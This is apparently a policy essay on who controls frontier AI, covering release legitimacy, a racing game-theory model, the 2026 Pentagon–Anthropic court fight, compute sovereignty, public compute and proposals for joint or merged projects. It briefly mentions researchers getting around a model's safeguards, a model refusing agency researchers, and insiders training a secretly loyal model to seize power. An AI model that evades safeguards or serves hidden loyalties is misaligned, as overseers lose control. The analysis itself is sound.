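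Abiri also argues that Anthropic knew it could have asked the public. In 2023 it had invited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model. Roughly half of their list overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tests. This shows that public participation is practical, but the overlap in principles doesn't measure how differently the two models behave. A company can also ignore the people it consults, so the experiment wouldn't have given Anthropic democratic authority either.

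The constitution concerns a model's behaviour, not its release, but the same argument applies to release. Even if a lab publishes the exact conditions under which it will release a model, the people exposed to the risk have had no part in choosing them. Chesterman similarly notes that writers on AI often say what "we" should do, although the companies and states with real power have different interests.

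One weakness of the argument is that companies release most products, including cars, without asking the public. Democratic control usually works through general rules, such as crash standards, and courts that can punish companies for breaking them. Private release decisions are therefore a problem mainly where those rules are missing or too weak for the harm at stake. This is often the case for frontier models. California, for example, can penalise a lab for breaking its own framework but can't tell it what level of risk is acceptable.

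A decision by a government isn't automatically democratic either. American voters elected the president who restricted Fable 5, but Congress never passed a law on when he could withdraw an AI model, and voters can't read the rules his administration now uses. Users in other countries, who had no vote, also lost access. International agreements don't make up for that lack of a say. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count in which only seven countries had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

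Under a more practical test from Rosenbacke and colleagues, a person has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and are accountable for failing to do so. The researchers ask each lab to say publicly who inside it can stop a model, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A proper answer needs a named person, a date and a number that others can measure, and someone must have used or tested the power to stop the model. A lab could publish all this without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. Publication would make responsibility clearer, but a lab with poor answers would face only embarrassment. The researchers present it as a first step before contracts and laws.

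Defenders of private release decisions can point to cases where companies held models back, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, the lab knew about the danger before any regulator could have. However, the public hears mainly about the cases that labs choose to announce, and there is no comparable list of models that labs put on sale despite their staff's concerns.

Governments are also slow to regulate. The Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and couldn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Chesterman describes a familiar dilemma in which regulating early is easier but means guessing about the risks, while waiting brings better evidence but makes change harder. The Fable 5 order shows that a government can act within days if it already has the legal power. But the government explained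 that order badly, so passing a law in advance would help with both speed and fairness.

Having several labs also gives some protection, because they can check one another. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, yet Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But competitors can examine only what a lab sells or chooses to reveal, and they may exaggerate a rival's faults. They also pressure each other to move faster, which can make the problem worse.

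### Why a lab won't slow down alone

According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic refuses to pause by itself because the least cautious developers could catch up. The table gives invented scores for two companies, and a higher score is better for the company.

| | Company B slows down | Company B keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
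| **Company A keeps going** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by keeping going. If B keeps going, A gets nothing by slowing down and 1 by keeping going. A therefore does better by keeping going whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both keep going and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its word. A penalty of more than one point for keeping going would solve it, because each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

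The labs' public statements fit a slightly different game. Suppose a company that keeps going while its rival slows down gets only 2, because it fears losing control of its own models. A company now does better by slowing down if its rival slows down, but still does better by keeping going if its rival keeps going. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A expects 3p from slowing down and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from keeping going. A should therefore slow down if p is more than a half.

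More competitors make this much harder. If A has four rivals, and any one of them continuing would spoil the result, A needs all four to slow down. Even if A is 80% sure that each will, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so A would keep going. A would need to be about 84% sure of each rival before slowing down made sense. Chinese labs make that confidence even harder to reach. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei expects the need to stay ahead of China to limit how far democracies can slow down.

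This argument applies to a slowdown long enough for rivals to overtake the lab that slows down, and no lab has tried one alone. OpenAI did stop some of its training while its competitors carried on, but those pauses were short and followed failures of its own security. A delay of a few weeks hurts a leading lab far less than losing its place at the frontier, which is the outcome marked zero in the table.

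If companies would gain by cheating on an agreement to slow down, only a law or some other penalty can hold them to it. If they would prefer to slow down together, reliable information about their rivals could be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union arranged to get such information in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile sites. Evaluators embedded in the labs could provide it too, but only if the labs let them tell competitors how fast each lab is training new models.

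## Government dependence on the companies, and their political influence

The US government tests frontier models and can restrict them, but it is also a customer of the companies that build them. In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department blacklisted it. The court papers from the dispute are unusually good evidence of how much a government needs a frontier lab and how much it can harm one.

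### Telling dependence and capture from lobbying

A government depends on a supplier it can't easily replace. It is better to judge this by what would happen if the supplier left, including how long a replacement would take and what would stop working in the meantime, than by the size of the contract. An agency can spend millions on software it could replace in a week. Marciniak considers private control of a service most dangerous when people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed.

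Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates rather than the public. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials, and companies can lobby for years without capturing a regulator. To establish capture, a critic has to show that a rule favours the industry at the public's expense and that the industry's influence produced it. Officials who never believed in regulation could also write a weak rule, and a rule that companies like may still serve the public. The evidence would be stronger if an agency adopted a company's draft over its own experts' objections, or dropped a case after a company complained.

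Dependence can lead to capture, since an agency that can't do without a product has a reason to be lenient with the company that sells it. But it can also prompt officials to try to control the supplier, as the Defense Department did.

### The dispute over limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

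These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Abiri points out that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude didn't cover its military models either.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that surveillance law was not written for what AI now makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

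A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use, according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD. If that is true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule those uses out. Hegseth objected to a supplier having any veto over the armed forces. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But a company that declines to sell its product for a certain use doesn't stop the government from buying another company's, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

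On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and stop the department's partners from working with it if it refused. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

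Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

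### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August.

The department based its case on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence of this. Once the department has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

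Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that the label didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to order a general boycott. Under her ruling, the department can still stop buying Claude by lawful means.

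The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it was applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which in the majority's view doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

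The courts also weighed similar facts differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This looks like an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin had dismissed because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The appeals court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

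The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any lab, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. That supports a warning from 17 former national security officials, whose brief is described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argue that companies will be reluctant to build safeguards if the department can exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes. They also point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it.

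The department does need to know that a tool will work in combat, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank close to the administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify telling a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department, which is roughly what Hegseth's announcement required.

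As of late November 2026, the department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other agencies remain free to buy it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, but bases this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

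### What each side could do to the other

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue and 0.15% of its annualised revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The government's power over Anthropic came mainly from its influence over other companies. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model for work on food and drug regulation, which is unrelated to the military.

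The estimates are Anthropic's own, but the government didn't rebut them. The losses never reached that scale, probably because Lin suspended the measures within a month. By then, government lawyers had also retreated from Hegseth's announcement, telling the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

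The department could find another supplier faster than it could remove Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But Abiri cites press reports that US Central Command kept using Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war with Iran, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. The department was therefore dependent on Claude, though that dependence may last months rather than years.

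Mythos created a different kind of dependence, because the government wanted the model for its unusual ability to find software vulnerabilities. In April, while the department was defending the blacklisting in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on the new model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it. A lab has the most leverage when it alone can offer something the state badly needs, but leads at the frontier tend to be short, so this leverage probably won't last long.

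The government came out of the dispute looking much stronger than Anthropic. The company could refuse to sign a contract and go to court, but it couldn't enforce its limits on a model it had already delivered. A smaller company with most of its sales in defence might have given in before a judge could help. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

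### If the government owned shares in a lab

A US government stake in OpenAI, an idea under discussion in 2026, would give the government a financial interest in a company it also buys from and regulates. The government set a precedent in August 2025, when it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel without a board seat.

At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 10% government stake would be worth $125 billion. If an agency delayed a model and the company's value fell by 4%, the government would lose $5 billion on paper. The officials deciding on the delay would know this, and so would the president who appointed them.

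The government already gains when companies do well, because it taxes their profits at 21%. But the tax applies to every lab, so the Treasury has little reason to prefer that one lab win a customer over another. If the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would gain whenever business moved there from Anthropic or Google. The Defense Department's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI would have looked far worse if the government had owned part of OpenAI, even if the officials involved had never thought about the share price.

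An independent fund could hold the government's stake as non-voting shares, with the same percentage of every large lab. This would remove most of the favouritism between labs, but the government would still lose money whenever it slowed the whole industry down. The main argument for a stake is that the public would get a share of the profits, but a tax could achieve much the same without making the government a shareholder.

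### Money, witnesses and access

The labs spend little on lobbying relative to their size. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while Meta reported about $24 million across all issues. Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

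These groups want different laws, so the industry has no single position that could capture Congress. But when AI companies and their investors fund both sides, candidates hear less from people with no money in the industry.

Industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI reportedly rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025. Some increase was predictable, because companies now build nearly all the leading models and know the most about them. The figure measures access to lawmakers, not whether the testimony changed any law.

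Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), looking for less visible kinds of influence. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence what problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The study is a good guide to how influence might work, but it has too few interviews to measure how often it succeeds.

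Control of information is probably the most serious of these for frontier AI, because government testers already rely on the labs for access to unreleased models. The staff and computing capacity that Anthropic has promised them would make them more reliant. This help may well improve the tests, but an agency that can't do its job without a company's engineers will find it harder to publish a damaging result about that company.

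### Company support for regulation

The labs often ask for regulation. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, and Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases. Chesterman finds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. A national law can also replace stricter state laws, so even a company that sincerely supports one can end up less strictly regulated.

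Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, before the governor signed it. Anthropic already published the kind of safety framework that the law requires, so it had to change less than a competitor that didn't. The match between the law and Anthropic's existing practice could be a sign of regulatory capture, or the legislature may have copied a sensible practice. A company's support for a law is better evidence of good faith when the law would force the company to do something expensive that it isn't already doing.

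Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Companies that feared binding rules got a mild substitute. But Trump had already ruled out mandatory licences in his June order, so the accord may reflect his own views more than the companies' influence.

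Other events suggest that the companies have not fully captured the government. The day after the accord, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The investigation, which Axios reported had been under way for weeks, is separate from the commission's earlier study of cloud partnerships. The Commerce Department had cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 in June, and the Defense Department was still fighting Anthropic in court in November.

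Regulatory capture is still possible on particular issues, since an administration can punish one company while giving the industry the light rules it wants. Anthropic's case suggests that officials may also use their power to make companies politically obedient, a danger that the usual theory of capture misses. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

### Countries without a frontier lab

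Most governments could never have had this argument with Anthropic because they have no comparable power over it. A country with no frontier lab and few AI chips depends on foreign companies and on the governments that control them, as Fable 5's users abroad found in June.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three questions about a country's computing capacity: whether the data centres are on its territory, which country's companies run them, and who supplies the chips. A data centre in Malaysia may be run by one American company and use chips supplied by another. Malaysia can tax the data centre, inspect it and cut off its electricity, but the US government can order the company that runs it to drop a customer, and can require a licence for its next shipment of chips.

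AI data centres are very unevenly distributed between countries. Oxford University data published by The New York Times in June 2025 showed them in only 32 countries, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations could use for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but there is little doubt that the United States has more than China.

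The type of chip matters as well as the number. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an earlier study by the same Oxford group, distinguishes countries whose public clouds offer chips suited to training advanced models from those that have only older chips, better suited to running trained models. Many other countries have neither. The government of a country with only the older chips can set rules for how people use AI on its territory, but it has no training runs to inspect.

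Open-weight models reduce some of this dependence, because a foreign developer can't withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. But the chips to run it still come from abroad, and the government gets the next version only if a foreign company decides to publish it. A model a few months behind the frontier may be good enough for a hospital system or a tax office, but it would be much less useful to a cyber defence agency whose attackers have the newest one.

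## Public compute, public projects and competition law

A government that doesn't want to depend on a few private labs can pay for chips or a model, join or take over a frontier project, or change the rules under which the companies compete. Each policy addresses a different kind of concentration, and hardly any would reduce the world's dependence on TSMC and ASML.

### Public compute for research

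Public compute is computing capacity that a public body funds and allocates for public purposes. Researchers apply for time on a machine, reviewers choose among the applications, and successful applicants pay little or nothing.

The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It combines time on government and university supercomputers with contributions from companies, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Marciniak warns that cloud credits can steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform. He wants universities to have enough computing capacity of their own to test companies' claims, and a resource that relies on company donations only partly meets that need.

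Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. The European Union has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres that also offer free help to start-ups, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), published by EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body. California plans a public cloud called CalCompute but has no chips for it. SB 53 requires a consortium to design the cloud and report to the legislature by January 2027.

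The table compares these programmes with OpenAI's fleet in December 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI.

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, at its launch in 2024 | about 3,800 | 0.2% |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2025 | about 6,300 | 0.4% |
| Europe's most powerful AI factory | about 25,000 | 1.4% |
| CalCompute | none | 0% |
| OpenAI | about 1,743,000 | 100% |

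The public figures are rough. The NAIRR figure is a reported 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77e18 operations a second) divided by the 16-bit speed of an H100, and the pilot has changed since its launch. The European figure comes from Agence Europe, which puts the most powerful AI factory at 25,000 processors. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer is about that size, and each of its GH200 chips counts as one H100. Older European machines would add somewhat more than 10,000. Even if the true public figures were all twice those in the table, the programmes together would have about 4% of OpenAI's capacity.

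These machines are still large enough for serious work. At 40% of peak speed, 25,000 H100s perform 1e19 operations a second, so they could repeat GPT-4's training in about 23 days. But hundreds of research groups share them. If Isambard-AI divided its chips equally among 500 teams, each would get 11. A public agency therefore has to choose between many small projects and one large model. Lovén (2026) points out in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that the people who write the allocation rules become the new gatekeepers.

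Public compute mainly changes who can study AI. It lets academics run open-weight models, repeat published experiments and test new methods at modest scale. It does little to change who builds frontier models, and it doesn't give researchers the access they need to inspect closed ones.

Britain and the United States plan bigger machines. Britain aims for 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, or about 106,000 H100-equivalents on the measure it uses for Isambard-AI. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Each Blackwell counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the machine would have many times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot.

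### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's plan is the largest. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s if the chips are as fast as Blackwells. That is nearly as much capacity as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

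EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of that decision. The four smaller sites can start with only 25,000 chips each. If OpenAI's fleet doubled every year, much more slowly than it has been growing, it would reach about 14 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

The funding is also uncertain. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* gives the maximum EU contribution to each project as €100 million or €200 million in the first phase and €400 million or €800 million in the second. Across seven projects, these contributions total €1 billion in the first phase, which is all the EU has firmly committed, and €4 billion in the second, which depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Member states are expected to match these sums, and the rest of the €30 billion must come from private investors.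 Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that 18 governments have promised about €3 billion. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget.

EuroHPC has since moved the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 to give governments time to finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that bidders for the larger sites have until 30 December 2026.

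The public won't own most of this capacity. Industry-led consortia will build and run the sites, and the EU and member states will buy computing time as an "anchor customer", much as labs commit to buying capacity from cloud companies. These purchases reduce the investors' risk in return for public access. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". A Spanish bid, for example, brings together the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the phone company Telefónica and others.

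The gigafactories could therefore weaken the American cloud companies' hold on Europe's compute without making that compute public. The chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), so the supply would remain subject to US export rules. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the chips.

### Publicly built models

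Some public institutions have used such machines to build models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, along with a smaller version. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded from that data websites whose owners had objected to AI crawlers, even if the pages had been collected before the objection.

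Training the model's 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3e24 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. This is about a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and a tenth of the lower estimate for GPT-4.5. The developers used up to 4,096 GH200 chips, which would need about 45 days at 40% of peak speed, or 4.4 million chip-hours. At commercial rents of $2–3 per chip-hour, that would cost perhaps $9–13 million. This excludes salaries and failed experiments, but a small country can easily afford a model of this kind.

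Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, so it does little to reduce concentration at the frontier. But a Swiss hospital or ministry can keep using a copy it has downloaded, as with any open-weight model. Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training data, which they can't do with most open-weight models.

A public model isn't necessarily under common control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to follow, such as clear membership, monitoring and penalties that increase with the offence. The principle that best distinguishes a commons from a company or a government agency is that most people affected by the rules can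 help change them.

By that test, Apertus is publicly built and open, but its users don't govern it. Anyone can copy the weights, but the universities decide what goes into the next version. BigScience came closer to user governance. More than 1,000 researchers built its model BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. They shared decisions about data and licensing, but people who only used the model had little say.

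Copying a model doesn't use it up, whereas catching fish depletes a fishery. But Garrido-Merchán argues that people can still benefit from a model without contributing to the work of hosting, documenting and maintaining it. This problem gets worse as models become outdated faster. A group that trains a model on donated computer time needs the same amount again a year later to replace it, while a company can pay for its next model out of sales.

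Lovén argues that open weights and public compute depend on each other. If a government publishes a model but provides no chips, only organisations with their own hardware can audit it. Storing Apertus's weights at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 chip. If a government instead pays for access to closed models, researchers depend on whoever grants it and still can't inspect the models' internals.

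### A joint project with allies

Public bodies could also try to build a frontier model together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory European governments created when particle accelerators became too expensive for any one of them. Frontier training has a similar cost problem. Belfield (2024) thinks, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that the analogy fails on security because CERN's discoveries have little military use and its members have included geopolitical rivals. He considers a joint American and Chinese frontier project neither feasible nor desirable.

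He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. In that programme, a private contractor leads the work, and countries that pay more get more access to the technology and the contracts. The programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would grow in stages:

1. Governments agree on funding and a site, and order the next generation of chips in advance.
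2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model as a pilot, with tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot works, members pay for larger clusters and give more users access.
4. The remaining private and national projects join, and chipmakers sell their best chips preferentially, or eventually only, to the partnership.
5. The members negotiate inspections and other agreements with rival states.

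Belfield compares the finished model to enriched uranium, which one plant produces and many power stations use. Licensed companies or agencies in each member country could adapt the model and sell access to it.

He ranks this partnership against private projects and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgments, and a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. The low feasibility ranking also affects the rest, since the partnership can provide its other benefits only if it goes ahead.

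Allies would bring money and, above all, parts of the chip supply chain, such as ASML and TSMC. They could threaten to withhold these if Washington excluded them, although Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection. He expects the United States to make the final decisions and the allies to receive notice, raise objections and keep the right to leave. A country such as Japan would not get a veto, but it would get contractual access to the best model, which is more than Fable 5's foreign users had in June 2026.

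In 2024, Belfield expected frontier training to soon become too expensive for nearly everyone except the largest technology companies and the labs they support. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised more than $100 billion each, so cost alone is now a weaker reason for companies to join a public partnership. No government has started one. The closest American programme, the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, gives scientists AI tools and uses the companies' models instead of replacing them.

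### Nationalisation

A government could instead take over the private labs already in its country. Belfield considers this very unlikely in the United States. The government would have to pay the market price or try to seize the companies, and Congress, the courts and the companies would resist a seizure. At recent valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $2.75 trillion, or around 14 times the federal government's annual research and development funding. That excludes Google DeepMind, which is part of a much larger company.

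The Defense Production Act probably wouldn't let the government take over AI companies. Belfield explains that it works mainly by making companies fill government orders first, which is far less intrusive than running them. If the government did take over, employees could leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and their shares would no longer give them a reason to stay.

Nationalisation would end private control over releases but give the executive branch control of both the models and the rules for using them. In 2026, Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's demands and go to court, but the managers of a state lab would usually have to obey or resign. A law could protect them, as it protects central bankers, but Congress would have to pass it before the takeover to guarantee that protection.

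### One project or several

Anyone who proposes merging the Western labs, whether under an alliance or one government, has to justify putting so much power in one place. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it could spend longer on safety. It could also combine the labs' chips and gain a bigger lead over China, which would let it slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own labs and working faster. Pausing might also be politically hard, even with a comfortable lead, if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China.

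The security argument for a single project is partly about the number of targets. As an invented example, suppose five labs each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with a 20% chance would be safer, even though it would be twice as vulnerable as any one lab. But Forethought warns that a single project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Governments could also help several labs protect themselves without merging them. According to Belfield, no lab in 2024 could reliably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, let alone a foreign intelligence service, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

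Despite these possible gains, a single project would remove several checks. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, because no competitor could win over its customers. Forethought also worries that insiders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and use it to help seize power, and that fewer outsiders would be able to detect this loyalty.

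A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and a law could bar the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought replies that competitors restrain a lab whether or not it agrees, whereas a project that became powerful enough could remove its own rules. It concludes that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, and stresses that no one should be very confident in a merger.

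The stakes of creating a single AI project depend a lot on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which AI speeds up its own development so much that the first project to reach AGI becomes a de facto world government. In that case, the number of people who control the project would matter more than almost anything else about it. If progress is slower and rivals catch up within months, a single project would concentrate power less, but the case for creating one would also be weaker.

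An international project could spread control across several governments. In a later note, which includes a draft treaty, Forethought tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. One model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and other countries founded in 1964. Forethought describes this approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. Intelsat's members invested in the system and had votes in proportion to their shares, so the United States could lead without owning all of it. But Intelsat didn't have to persuade its members to give up their own defence satellites, while a frontier AI project would have the much harder task of persuading its members to give up their own AI for national defence.

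### What competition law could change

Competition law would leave the labs in private hands but could limit what their owners do with them. Merger control already exists, but it applies only when companies combine. It could stop OpenAI from buying Anthropic, but it can't create a new lab or stop an existing one from growing. It also tends to miss deals in which a company hires a rival's staff or rents its chips.

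In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for rules that apply before any harm occurs. They take these rules from the law on railways, telephone networks and electricity, industries in which a few companies control something that everyone else needs.

**Separation** bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of the supply chain. In 1906 the United States stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway could favour its own coal over a competitor's. A similar rule for AI would stop cloud companies from owning labs. It would remove Google's conflict of interest between DeepMind and Anthropic, and regulators could enforce it easily because they would only need to check whether a cloud company owns a lab.

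But the rule might reduce competition between labs. DeepMind would lose Google's advertising profits and would have to rent its chips. It would probably need about as much money for computing as OpenAI does, and few investors could provide that every year. If the rule also banned minority stakes, Anthropic would lose two of its largest investors, though it now has other funding.

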